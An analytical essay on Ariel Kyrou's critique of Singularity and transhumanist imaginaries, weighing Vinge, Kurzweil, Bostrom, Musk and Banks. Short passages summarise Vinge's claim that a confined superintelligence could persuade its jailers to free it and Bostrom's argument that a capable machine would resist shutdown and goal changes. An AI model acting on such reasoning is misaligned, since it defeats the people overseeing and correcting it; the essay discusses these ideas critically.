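# Ariel Kyrou's critique of the Singularity and of transhumanist stories about superintelligence

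## Who Ariel Kyrou is, and what the Singularity means

Ariel Kyrou is a French journalist and essayist who studies how science fiction shapes the way people think about technology. Since 2009 he has argued that Silicon Valley's talk of a coming superintelligence, an intelligence far above the human level in nearly every domain, is a belief with religious imagery. In his view, the people who built this belief took it from novels and films and forget that these are fiction. His main targets are the Singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and the future becomes unpredictable, and transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take humans beyond their biological limits. Those ideas reached a wide public largely through the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, and the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom.

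Ariel Kyrou approaches the Singularity as a reader of stories. Dufayet (2025), in *Entretien avec Ariel Kyrou (janvier 2025)*, introduces him as a writer who combines works of the imagination with art and philosophy to think about the present. He is on the chief editorial team of *Multitudes*, a French journal of politics, art and philosophy, and teaches "imaginaries of the future" at the University of Versailles Saint-Quentin-en-Yvelines. He also co-wrote a 2016 television documentary on the American novelist Philip K. Dick and wrote a book about him, *ABC Dick* (2021).

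Three of his other books matter most here. *Google God* (2010) is about the search company. In *Dans les imaginaires du futur* (2020, paperback 2023), Kyrou treats television series, films, comics and novels as sources of knowledge about the dead ends of ecology and of an all-digital society, and then looks for other ways forward. Dufayet identifies two collective stories at the centre of that book, one of technological apocalypse and one of environmental apocalypse. The title of *Philofictions* (2024) is Kyrou's word for fictions that open philosophical questions and possible futures while being openly fictional. Short "interludes" between its chapters each discuss a single work, such as Kim Stanley Robinson's climate novel *The Ministry for the Future* or the series *Watchmen*.

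The noun "imaginary" here translates the French *imaginaire* and means the stock of images, stories and myths through which a group pictures the world and its future. An imaginary need not be false. Someone who has never read any computer science still has some picture of a thinking machine, very likely from a film, and engineers and investors grew up with the same films.

Transhumanism has its own imaginary, which in some versions includes merging with machines. Kyrou told Dufayet that people tend to date the movement from a talk Vinge gave in 1993, though he also named earlier thinkers, such as the Jesuit philosopher Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and the mathematician John von Neumann. The biologist Julian Huxley had already used the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. A World Transhumanist Association followed at the end of the 1990s, and a French association, Technoprog, in 2010.

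### A point past which prediction fails

Vinge taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. According to Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his first printed piece on the Singularity appeared in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, and he used the idea in a novel three years later. A talk he gave in March 1993, at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, made the idea famous.

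*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge saw four ways this intelligence might arise. The first, and the only one that is artificial intelligence in the usual sense, was that computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Alternatively, large networks and their users might together become a single superhumanly intelligent entity. The link between people and computers might also become so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman. Finally, biologists might improve the human intellect directly.

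The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge expected the event within a generation mainly because hardware was improving steadily. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising things "in thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. At the end of 2026, that period has not yet ended.

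Vinge argued that one such invention would end an era because it would start a feedback loop. A greater-than-human intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities, each arriving sooner than the last. He compared the change to the step from natural selection, which tries things out in the world over many generations, to human thought, which tries them out in the head thousands of times faster. The result would be "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He credited the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 had described an "ultraintelligent machine" able to design better machines than any person could. Good called it the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge doubted it would be so docile, writing that such a machine would no more be a human tool than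 humans are the tools of rabbits.

He also thought that nobody could stop the process if it was possible at all. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so banning one merely guarantees that someone else makes it first. Locking the machine up would fail too, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than its jailers could surely, over some years of its own time, give them "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He expected strict built-in rules to make a machine less capable, so competition would favour less restricted models.

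In the talk, Vinge called the physical extinction of the human race "one possibility", and he was not sure it was the most frightening one. He had hoped that intelligence amplification, using computers to improve people instead of replacing them, would be safer. He thought it was probably easier too, since it only adds to human beings who already exist. But a reader of his draft warned that amplified individuals would make "a rather sinister elite", and in the end he claimed only that the approach might give people more options. Even the best outcome troubled him, because he thought a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would become a repeating tape, while one that grew might have little fellow-feeling left for the person it once was.

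Vinge also considered what would happen if the Singularity never came. He took seriously both the arguments against thinking machines made by the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, and a dispute about hardware. Most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers were ten to forty years away from the raw power of a brain. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than others assumed, in which case the computers of the day might be short by a factor of ten billion. If either objection held, Vinge expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The world would have some very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably see the period as a golden age, but it would also be "an end of progress". Vinge had thus described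 what evidence would count against his forecast. In 2007 he returned to the question in a talk for the Long Now Foundation called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

### Danger without malice

Vinge argued for the danger mostly by analogy, with jailers and with how humans treat animals. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues in steps. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at finding means to ends, and almost any degree of it can go with almost any end, so a machine's brilliance would not guarantee decent goals. Such a machine could be dangerous if someone worded its goal badly. If told to make people smile, it might find that paralysing their facial muscles works better than telling jokes. If told to make as many paperclips as possible, it would have no reason to stop at a million. Certain intermediate steps help whatever the goal is: staying switched on, keeping anyone from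 altering the goal, and gathering energy and materials. People need those materials too and can reach the off switch, so a sufficiently capable machine would have a reason to get them out of the way. It could do so without hating anyone or feeling anything, just by choosing actions that score well by its measure. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether its makers could notice and correct the mistake before the machine was strong enough to stop them.

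Others were making similar points. Lacroix (2014), in *Sauvegardez votre vie (pour l'éternité) !*, reported from California on Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who had warned in 2008 that not every optimisation is friendly, since by purely economic measures a society without old or disabled people might count as an improvement. Bostrom calls the gravest dangers existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second category would include a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if billions of people were alive under it.

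### The arithmetic of doubling

Kurzweil is the optimist of the three and the one who plots technological progress as a curve. His best-known books on the subject are *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005, published in French as *Humanité 2.0*) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Google hired him in 2012.

Kurzweil's central idea is the "law of accelerating returns". Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, describes a feedback loop in which people use the best methods of one stage of technology to build the next, so each stage arrives faster than the one before. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more money and effort, which speeds up progress further. Each method eventually reaches its limits, but another then takes over. He expected the shrinking of transistors to reach its limits by 2019. He counted the integrated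 circuit as the fifth such method in computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

Comparing two quantities shows why he thinks most forecasts fall short. Both start at 1, but one grows by 1 each year and the other doubles.

| After | Adding 1 a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4 | 8 |
| 10 years | 11 | 1,024 |
| 20 years | 21 | about 1 million |
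| 30 years | 31 | about 1 billion |

Exponential growth is hard to tell apart from linear growth for the first few years, and Kurzweil holds that people intuitively expect the linear kind. He applies the same reasoning to progress as a whole. In 2001 he said that its rate was doubling every decade, and concluded that the next 25 years would bring as much progress as a century at the 2001 rate. Steady doubling alone would yield only about 67 years' worth, so the rest has to come from his further claim that the acceleration is itself accelerating.

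Kurzweil's later figures for computing point to slower growth than he had predicted. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he calculates that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had when his 2005 book came out. That is a doubling roughly every sixteen months. The growth is still exponential, but in 2001 he had put the doubling time at one year and expected it to keep shrinking.

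Kurzweil predicted a machine with human-level intelligence for 2029 and the Singularity for 2045. His 2005 book uses Alan Turing's test for the first, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a person's. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) described the Singularity as the point where technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. He expected the machine intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) traces the 2045 date to an extrapolation of hardware, combined with a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society on a large scale. The guess is the weak part, because the price trend can be used to project how much computing people will be able to buy, but not what they will manage to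 do with it.

Kurzweil expected researchers to have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s and to use its methods in AI software. Developers instead built the AI systems of 2026 mainly by training neural networks on vast amounts of text and other data. This is evidence against his account of how machines would reach the human level, but not necessarily against his date for it.

Kurzweil has kept both dates, 2029 and 2045. He told BBC Science Focus, in *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, that 2029 was starting to look conservative. In a lecture reported in MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he again gave 2045 as the year when people will have fully merged with AI and their intelligence will "expand a millionfold". Molecule-sized robots would make this possible by entering the brain through the capillaries and connecting it to the cloud.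 He said that the threats from AI are real and that people can control them. In September 2026 the Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported, in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, that he stood by his forecasts. He does not see the merger as a loss of humanity, because people made the machines. Machine intelligence "did not come from Mars," he says in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026).

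### The word in 2026

Several heads of technology companies now say that the Singularity has begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects their statements. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed in July. Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors in August that the world had entered it on January 1. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun this year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was a little more cautious and spoke of "the foothills".

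They mostly mean speed. Stripe saw the number of companies incorporating through its service more than double, and OpenAI published 722 AI-generated mathematical papers in October, on more than 370 open problems. Kahn accordingly defines the Singularity as a turning point when AI drives technological change faster than humans can keep up. For Vinge, the essence was the creation of a superhuman intellect, and he wrote that without one the world would merely get a glut of technical riches it never properly absorbed. Kurzweil's version includes the merger of brains and machines, which he still places about two decades away. A person can therefore accept that the Singularity has begun in Kahn's 2026 sense and still doubt that it will ever come in the sense Vinge gave it in 1993 or Kurzweil in 2005.

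## From Google to Elon Musk: Kyrou's argument from 2009 to 2018

Kyrou (2009) began his argument with Google. In *La mutation androïde de Google*, an article for *Multitudes*, he argued that the company's products looked modest but were based on an "insane" imaginary. He thought Google had inherited it from the strong artificial intelligence of the late 1950s. Strong AI is the view that a suitably programmed computer would really think, not merely imitate thinking. He suggested Singularity University as a symbol of this imaginary. It was a summer school that Google was to fund from June 2009, and it revolved around Kurzweil's idea of the Singularity. The article's abstract describes Kurzweil as a "techno-prophet" and his doctrine as a "dogma", according to which life lies in the way matter is organised, not in matter itself, and is therefore information.

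If that were true, a company that organises the world's information would already be handling what minds are made of. Kyrou thought this implied that, within a generation or two, people would have personal information agents instead of PCs. Google's AI might even "live" through robots that acted as guardian angels and knew everything about their owners. He said he was not joking when he added that these robots could become their owners' "best friends".

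Calling a doctrine a dogma does not refute it, and philosophers still disagree about whether the right organisation is enough to make a mind. Most forecasts about superintelligence do not depend on the answer. Bostrom's paperclip machine would be just as dangerous if nothing in it were alive. Kurzweil's merger of people and machines depends much more on the doctrine, since he expects a person to remain the same person after most of their thinking has moved to the cloud. The guardian angels' robot bodies are lagging, but software agents that know a lot about their users are ordinary products in 2026, and some users treat them as friends.

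Kyrou's book *Google God* followed a year later. In a blog review also titled *Google God*, the French network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2010) writes that one of the book's theses is that to understand Google, one has to understand the books its founders and engineers read. He liked that Kyrou knew this culture and quoted Philip K. Dick where another critic of the company had quoted Kant and Plato.

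Bortzmeyer also reports two of the book's arguments about money. Kyrou thought Google profited so much from advertising precisely because its founders disliked and distrusted it. Their rivals drove readers away with enormous banners, while Google chose discreet advertisements that people would tolerate. Kyrou also thought the question of whether Google serves or exploits its users was badly framed. Borrowing an image from the economist Yann Moulier-Boutang, he compared the company to a beekeeper, who exploits the bees but needs them to thrive, and whose bees return to the hive of their own accord. Neither argument depends on what anyone at Google had read, but in both, a company's sincerity and its profit go together.

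### A government report and a range of phones

*Les imaginaires de l'intelligence artificielle* (Kyrou, 2018), a working paper for a research laboratory at the technological university of Compiègne, is Kyrou's fullest treatment of Silicon Valley from these years. It starts with a report on French national AI strategy that Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, delivered in March 2018. On the first page of the report's introduction, Villani wrote that fiction had shaped how both the public and researchers see AI, and that it sometimes guides the field's long-term aims. He even wrote that this alliance of fiction and research was probably the essence of AI. Kyrou asked what that alliance looked like in California.

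Kyrou noticed that Villani used stories too. A government that wants the public to accept AI has to make it credible, which requires some distance from the whims of the American giants. It also needs a good story to make AI desirable. Villani's team printed short stories between the chapters of the report. In one, by Anne-Caroline Paucot, an automated pizza seller refuses a woman a spicy pizza because of her haemorrhoids, and she faces a 30% insurance penalty if she insists. In another, by Olivier Paquet, networked AIs on the island of Oléron turn out to be good at looking after its forest and shore. Kyrou read this as an invitation to Europe to tell its own, more ecological story about AI, against the dream of a superintelligence that overtakes humanity. So he does not object to people in power using fiction, and regretted only that Villani never looked in detail at how the big companies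 use it.

Kyrou begins his own detailed account with Andy Rubin, who founded Android, sold it to Google in 2005 and ran it there as its system spread to most of the world's smartphones. To show what the system could do, Google sold phones and tablets under the name Nexus. In *Blade Runner*, Ridley Scott's 1982 film of a Philip K. Dick novel, the Nexus 6 is an android that looks just like a person. In January 2016, after leaving Google, Rubin posted a message celebrating the "birth" of Roy Batty, the film's most frightening Nexus 6, with a picture of the android's identity file showing an activation date of 8 January 2016. Kyrou wrote that it was "as if" Google's phones were first steps towards building the film's androids.

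The name and the message are good evidence that Rubin loved the film, but much weaker evidence that it affected what the phones did. For that part of the argument, Kyrou relies on the words "as if". He was more cautious about transhumanism, treating this shared world of images as perhaps one of its many distant sources. He called it a formidable engine of creation that risks sliding into ideology. He also pointed out that *Blade Runner* is above all a criticism of societies short on humanity, in which the man who hunts androids proves less human than some of them. That criticism apparently did not stop Rubin from naming a product line after the androids.

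HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is a better example. Kubrick worked on it with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke and with Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research and an avid science fiction reader. A leading researcher therefore helped invent the fictional machine that later researchers grew up with. Kyrou concluded that ideas travel in both directions between laboratories and novels, and he thought the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia had been too hasty on this point.

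Kyrou also saw HAL behind Google's founders. Larry Page told an audience in the early 2000s that the ultimate search engine would be at least as intelligent as people. Sergey Brin told *Newsweek* in 2004 that people would be better off with all the world's information connected directly to their brains, or with an artificial brain smarter than their own. Kyrou called this "cybernetic madness" and linked it to Google's computerised glasses and to Brin's talk of an implant as a light version of Google. He compared the implant to those in a 1987 novel by George Alec Effinger, whose characters plug knowledge and whole personalities into their heads. Both founders later spoke far more cautiously.

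In 2018 Kyrou thought Kurzweil, whom Google had hired six years earlier, still seemed very far from building the AI that Google's founders dreamed of. But he conceded that what had been impossible was becoming conceivable, if only in the very long term. Eight years later AI systems are writing research papers in mathematics, and Page's remark looks more like an early description of where the industry was going. Kyrou may well be right about where the ambition came from, but "madness" was a judgment about whether it could succeed, and so far the evidence is mostly against that judgment.

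### Musk's neural lace

In June 2016, at the Code Conference in California, Elon Musk argued for the technology that his company Neuralink would later develop. He expected machines to surpass human intelligence within about thirty years, by so much that people would be to AI what pets are to people. He proposed that people join with the machines before then. In his view, people are already cyborgs, because a phone and its apps give anyone powers that a president of the United States lacked twenty years earlier. But he thought the connection limited them, because eyes take in a great deal at once while fingers on a keyboard send out very little. Musk therefore wanted a digital layer inside the skull, a "neural lace", to speed up communication between brain and computer.

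Kyrou objected that Musk never explained how his proposal would work. He objected even more to its picture of a human being as a black box with inputs and outputs, whose intelligence is whatever an IQ test might measure. That picture largely leaves out hearing, smell, taste, touch, dreams and anything unconscious. Kyrou doubted that what people see and feel can be reduced to data at all. He attributed the proposal to technological solutionism, the writer Evgeny Morozov's name for the belief that technology alone can solve social problems. He also traced it to popular films and comics. In his account, the world ruled by machines and Musk's role as the hero who sees the truth before everyone else come from *The Matrix*, the superpowers from *RoboCop* and the Fantastic Four, and Musk's complaint that people will not react until they see robots killing in the street from *The Terminator*.

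These objections damage Musk's philosophy more than his engineering. Typing is slow, and Neuralink's first human implant, in January 2024, allowed a paralysed man to move a computer cursor by thought, which is a real gain in output for someone who had very little. But Musk's argument has a gap that Kyrou only touched on when he called the solution simplistic. A faster connection lets people send their thoughts more quickly without improving the thoughts. If machines were ever as far ahead of people as people are of cats, faster communication would not let people catch up. Musk would need to show that the added layer does some of the thinking, and then explain in what sense the result is still the person.

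### Why the quarrel with Zuckerberg changed little

In the summer of 2017, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called it irresponsible to imagine apocalyptic scenarios about AI. Musk answered on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about the subject and that Zuckerberg's understanding of it was limited. The press treated the exchange as a clash of two philosophies. That winter, in a supplement on AI, *Le Monde* put Zuckerberg among the "techno-optimists", Musk among the "militant alarmists" and Kurzweil among the "apostles of superintelligence".

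Kyrou was not sure the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg was genuine. Three months before it, Zuckerberg had presented his own project to link the brain directly to Facebook, which would let people write and give commands by thought. This project is close to Musk's neural lace, and both are close to Kurzweil's idea of a brain connected to AI in the cloud. Musk and Zuckerberg also both treated intelligence as performance and believed that the superpowers of new technology could cure humanity's ills by themselves.

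Kyrou traced the difference in tone between Zuckerberg and Musk to their positions. Zuckerberg identified with his network and with the power it gave him to "do good", so a reassuring story suited him. Musk had several companies, mostly in futuristic transport, and liked to appear as the saviour of humanity. He was an acknowledged model for Tony Stark, the billionaire hero of the *Iron Man* films. Musk openly embraced the childlike side of the story, while Zuckerberg only implied it, and Kyrou thought their followers could see themselves in either version. He concluded that the two stories "complement each other more than they clash". Either can make a listener want a brain implant, for protection if Musk has frightened them or for convenience if Zuckerberg has charmed them.

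Kyrou was gentler on Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Tim Cook of Apple. Their companies were also investing heavily in AI, notably in the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, but he saw little sign of godlike ambitions in their announcements. He wondered whether Bezos and Cook were simply more cautious, or whether they were closer to the everyday AI of Villani's short stories. He did not decide, and public announcements are a poor basis for deciding because companies choose what to say in them.

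### What Kyrou said about corporate interest

In 2018 Kyrou asserted that the men's postures differ because they reflect the short-term positions of their companies, and of the men themselves as "media princes". He offered this as an explanation of why their stories differ, but he only asked questions about why they tell such stories at all. He asked what it means to take one's fictions for science, whether it is "naivety or calculation", and whether it is stupidity in the service of an ego or a media strategy to help the AI "pill" go down in the company's most everyday business. He then moved on to the merits of science fiction without answering them. The paper draws on an article he had published that April in the review *Raison présente*, "Les imaginaires transhumanistes de la Silicon Valley", but no firmer claim about their motives from that year has turned up.

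The everyday business Kyrou had in mind is the AI that people meet when they deal with a bank, an insurer, a delivery firm or a call centre, often without having chosen to. He did not explain how talk of superintelligence would make people more willing to accept this AI. It might make a dull product seem part of a great historical change, or too minor to worry about. A researcher could test either idea by checking whether people who have just heard such talk are more willing to accept automated decisions about their insurance, but Kyrou offered no evidence of that kind.

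Even if Musk's motive were known for certain, that would not settle whether his forecast is true. He might have forecast superintelligence within thirty years only to sell implants, and it might still arrive by then. Motive matters most when a speaker asks to be taken at his word. Musk gave his audience a date and a comparison with pets, so it is reasonable to ask what he stood to gain. Bostrom's argument about badly worded goals, by contrast, comes in steps that readers can check without trusting him.

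Kyrou's theory may also explain too much. If Musk's alarm serves his companies and Zuckerberg's reassurance serves his, it is hard to imagine a statement about AI from a company head that would count against the theory. Bezos and Cook had the same everyday products to sell and at least as much reason to make them acceptable, yet by Kyrou's own account they hardly told the story at all. Commercial interest alone therefore cannot produce it. To make the theory testable, Kyrou would have to specify in advance which companies should sound the alarm and which should reassure, or what a warning that hurt the person giving it would look like. Whether such warnings exist can be checked in the public record, which other critics have examined more closely.

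Kyrou may be wrong to treat naivety and calculation as alternatives, as his own book suggests. He argues that Google's founders made a fortune from advertising because they sincerely disliked it, and that a beekeeper can care for bees while exploiting them. Musk could likewise fully believe a prophecy that helps sell his product, which seems at least as likely as either option in the paper.

### Film clichés, or Iain M. Banks?

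In 2018 Kyrou also criticised Kurzweil, Musk, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and Bryan Johnson, who runs a company that makes brain interfaces. He said that their version of AI owes less to the subtleties of literature than to film clichés, of which they see only the surface. More generally, he accused Silicon Valley's leading figures of having an imagination in the style of Marvel and Walt Disney. He knew of exceptions, and mentioned that Musk often speaks of his debt to Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, about a long struggle against the decline of a civilisation spread over many planets.

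These men's reading habits are now better documented. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, describe the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks as the declared favourite of Musk, Zuckerberg, Bezos and Sam Altman. Their evidence is good for the first three, but for Altman they cite only commentators who see a resemblance between the novels and OpenAI's plans. Musk called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" in June 2018, five months before Kyrou's paper came out, and named his family office after the novel *Excession*. Zuckerberg picked *The Player of Games* for his public reading list in 2015. Bezos called Banks "a huge personal favourite" when Amazon was trying to adapt the novels as a television series. The paper also names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who have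 both praised the books as a picture of life after advanced AI.

Banks's series is about the Culture, a far-future civilisation without money or compulsory work, which superintelligent machines called Minds run for everyone's benefit. Banks wrote that humans there have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Musk's remark about pets is much closer to this than to *The Matrix*, where machines farm people for energy. The phrase "neural lace" comes from the Culture novels too. Kyrou found the phrase vivid but nebulous, and discussed Banks a few pages later without connecting it to him. His account of the sources is therefore at best incomplete for the example he treated at greatest length. Bezos's enthusiasm for the series also weakens the exemption Kyrou gave him, since Bezos could be drawn to a utopia without mentioning it in his company's announcements.

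Banks was a socialist who disliked the very rich, and Boucher and McAvan think the billionaires have read a complicated author simplistically. But they also criticise the novels. The Culture has a secret service, Special Circumstances, which does dirty work for good ends. In *The Player of Games*, the Minds trick a champion player into a contest that brings down a cruel empire. A reader who misses the irony learns that clever beings may manipulate lesser ones if the result is good. Some characters do doubt the Culture, and one in *Consider Phlebas* tells a Culture agent, "You're ruled by your machines." But the doubters tend to defeat themselves, which leaves the machines' paradise as the only decent option. Boucher and McAvan conclude that billionaires can use the novels because the novels really do put machine minds on a level with human life or above it.

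Boucher and McAvan also assert what Kyrou only asked, that belief in a coming superintelligence helps people put up with the disruption of their jobs because it promises abundance afterwards. They connect this with a calculation in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which allows for as many as 10<sup>58</sup> digital lives in the future. The 10<sup>10</sup> or so people alive in the coming decades are one part in 10<sup>48</sup> of that number, so almost any harm to them could seem acceptable. The arithmetic is correct, but it justifies harm only if one counts possible lives equally with actual ones and believes that the harm makes those future lives more likely. Boucher and McAvan do not show that any head of an AI company reasons in this way. They also say that the novels served as ready-made material for justifying the companies' plans but did not cause them.

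The disagreement over Banks matters because Kyrou's remedy is good science fiction. He presents the Culture novels as an experiment in imagining other societies without endorsing a thesis in advance, though he concedes they are less critical of technology than Dick's stories. He hopes that people who know many such invented worlds will be less easily taken in by a single prophecy, but Musk, Zuckerberg and Bezos had all read about at least one of the more sophisticated worlds.

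## Transhumanism as a belief: Kyrou's argument from 2020 to 2026

In 2018 Kyrou wrote mainly about Silicon Valley's stories of superintelligence. Two years later, in *Dans les imaginaires du futur*, he discussed that technological end of the world alongside the ecological one. In a January 2025 interview with Dufayet for the journal *Études littéraires*, he explained how the two stories affect people in combination.

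Kyrou calls the effect of these two stories *sidération*, the state of being too stunned to act. The technological story paralyses people with the promise of going beyond every limit, and the ecological one with the announcement that limits are coming back. If machines are the solution to all of humanity's ills, he asks, what is left to do except worship them? People feel just as helpless in the face of an ecological catastrophe. Anyone who takes in both stories suffers a kind of "implosion" and ends up inert.

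Kyrou feels philosophically closer to the writers who predict collapse than to those who expect technology to decide everything. He also finds the ecological story harder to define, because not all films and novels about a ruined Earth make a case for protecting it. In *Interstellar* (2014), for instance, people give up on Earth and look for another planet, which Kyrou compares to Elon Musk's "plan B".

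One of Kyrou's examples fits his theory poorly. *Comment tout peut s'effondrer*, a French book of 2015, uses figures on pollution and vanishing species to argue that the present economic system is heading for its end, and it bases a programme of mutual aid on that prediction. *Sidération* is a good name for a mood that many readers will recognise, but Kyrou has no evidence that either story causes it or makes its audience passive. In *Philofictions* (2024), he concedes that nobody knows scientifically how much power imaginaries have, and that it may be strong, tiny or different for each person.

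Kyrou offers John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) as a way out of the mood. In it, a hacker living under total surveillance discovers Precipice, a town whose people rebuilt it on ecological lines after an earthquake and hold much of it in common.

### "A new belief"

Kyrou told Dufayet that the double image of one world ending and a new one beginning comes from the Bible. He called transhumanism "a new belief" that relies as much on traditional religious imagery, notably the figure of Christ, as on blind faith in the intellectual power of machines and algorithms that do not exist yet. In its strongest form, the technological story is about "becoming god", and the augmented human is the latest version of the superman. Kyrou included Musk's brain implants in this story, along with the books of the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which humanity gives birth to artificial creatures that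 escape the limits of living things. He objected that Moravec treats the mind as separable from the body, so that it could move into the carcass of a robot and enjoy an "entirely metallic" immortality.

Several of the most striking details in the interview come from Dufayet. She called Kurzweil the guru of a sect without God, and quoted his 2011 reply when asked whether God exists: "Not yet." Kyrou brought up the engineer Anthony Levandowski as a sign that the United States had gone a step further. Dufayet explained that Levandowski, who had worked on Google's self-driving car, was behind Way of the Future, a religious movement that promises a new deity based on AI. The phrase "Gospel 2.0" is also hers. As evidence for the Christian imagery, Kyrou himself only recommends watching videos of Kurzweil, and he does not describe any of them. Levandowski's church is weak evidence about the many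 other people who expect superintelligence.

Kyrou could have found better support in a text he knows well, the 1993 talk that made the Singularity famous. In this founding document of the movement, Vinge writes about becoming god in almost those words. He calls the coming events "transcendental". He describes the dream of perfectly obedient superhuman machines, which he thought unworkable, as a universe full of "benevolent gods", and adds that one of his wishes might be to become one of them. Near the end, he approvingly quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, for whom God is what mind becomes once it has "passed beyond the scale of our comprehension".

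The religious reading fits Bostrom much less well. His main worry is a very capable machine with a badly worded goal, and a reader can accept that worry without hoping for immortality or expecting anyone to be saved. Dufayet and Kyrou did not discuss it. Dufayet summarised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a book about two risks, biopolitical abuses such as eugenics and environmental disasters caused by the unlimited growth of AI, and Kyrou agreed.

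### Vinge's novel against Vinge's talk

Kyrou's best example is his comparison, made in 2018 and again in 2025, of Vinge's talk with *Marooned in Realtime* (1986, in French *La captive du temps perdu*), a novel Vinge had published seven years before the talk. In her review *Murder in deep time* (2009), the writer Jo Walton credits the novel with introducing the idea of the Singularity, though Vinge had already written about the idea in a magazine.

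The characters in *Marooned in Realtime* have travelled into the future inside "bobbles", sealed spheres in which time stands still. Those who come out after a certain date in the 23rd century find an Earth without people. Some 300 survivors gather to start again, but someone sabotages the machinery so that one of their leaders, Marta Korolev, stays outside when the others jump ahead. She lives alone for forty years and dies. A detective, Wil Brierson, looks for her killer and hears the suspects' theories about where everybody else went. The Publishers Weekly reviewer thought in 1988 that the murder plot was "a bust" but enjoyed the mystery of the disappearance, which the survivors hotly dispute.

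Kyrou quotes two of the theories. One character tells Brierson that by 2200 people knew how to increase their own intelligence, and that humanity reached a higher state rather than going extinct. Another believes that science gave every human animal the nerve to act like a little god, until the Earth could no longer bear it and everything collapsed under its own weight. Other characters suspect aliens or an asteroid. Vinge presents none of them as right, and Kyrou admires him for it.

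According to Kyrou, Vinge's talk presented the first character's theory as science. Under this theory, people either refuse to merge with the machines and die out, or merge and become something nobody can foresee. Kyrou told Dufayet that the text was extremely weak scientifically and an unintended caricature, and that Vinge was "almost more rational" as a novelist than as a scientist.

Kyrou uses this comparison to separate two words that he had long confused. He uses "posthumanism" for the question of what may come after classical humanism, which has many possible answers, some without machines. He likes Richard Matheson's *I Am Legend* (1954), in which the last ordinary man discovers that some of the infected are turning into a new human species and that he is now the abnormal one. Transhumanism seems to Kyrou to leave no uncertainty about what comes next. By these definitions, the novel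 is posthumanist and the talk is transhumanist. He does not apply them strictly. When Dufayet suggested that one of Moravec's titles was explicitly posthumanist, Kyrou agreed, although Moravec's robots are the kind of single technological destiny he was complaining about.

The distinction is useful, but the talk is a poor example of certainty. In it, Vinge says "maybe it won't happen at all" and discusses what people would then see. He also describes an outcome other than extinction or merger, in which some people might stay as they are and the goal for them would be "benign treatment", perhaps even with the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. He compares the Singularity to an avalanche that small things can trigger, and thinks people are free to set the initial conditions, though it is hard to know which nudge is right.

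Kyrou's critique is stronger on the question of choice. Vinge is unsure whether the Singularity is possible, but he is fairly sure that nobody could decide against it. He says that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," because competition would defeat any ban. Kyrou worries about people feeling powerless, so it is fair for him to criticize this view.

Vinge's later talks count against Kyrou's picture of him as a careful novelist but a careless scientist. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), Vinge presented the Singularity as one scenario among several, though the one he had been "peddling for a long time". *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) says that a good science fiction writer or scenario planner should always be considering alternative outcomes, and it works some out. In one, the "Age of Failed Dreams", nobody learns to write the necessary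 software. Big projects collapse in increasingly spectacular ways, buyers lose interest in faster chips that no one can use properly, and chip-makers slow down. Vinge imagines elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around old people's homes and asking where the Singularity is.

He then looked thousands of years ahead. Humanity might return to a nuclear stand-off, made worse by environmental stress. It might enter a golden age in which population falls peacefully and everyone lives well. Or civilisation might repeatedly fall and recover, a "Wheel of Time" that he found much more plausible than the golden age. He still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. But these scenarios show the plural, partly ecological thinking that Kyrou praises in the novel, and Kyrou doesn't mention them in the 2018 paper or the interview.

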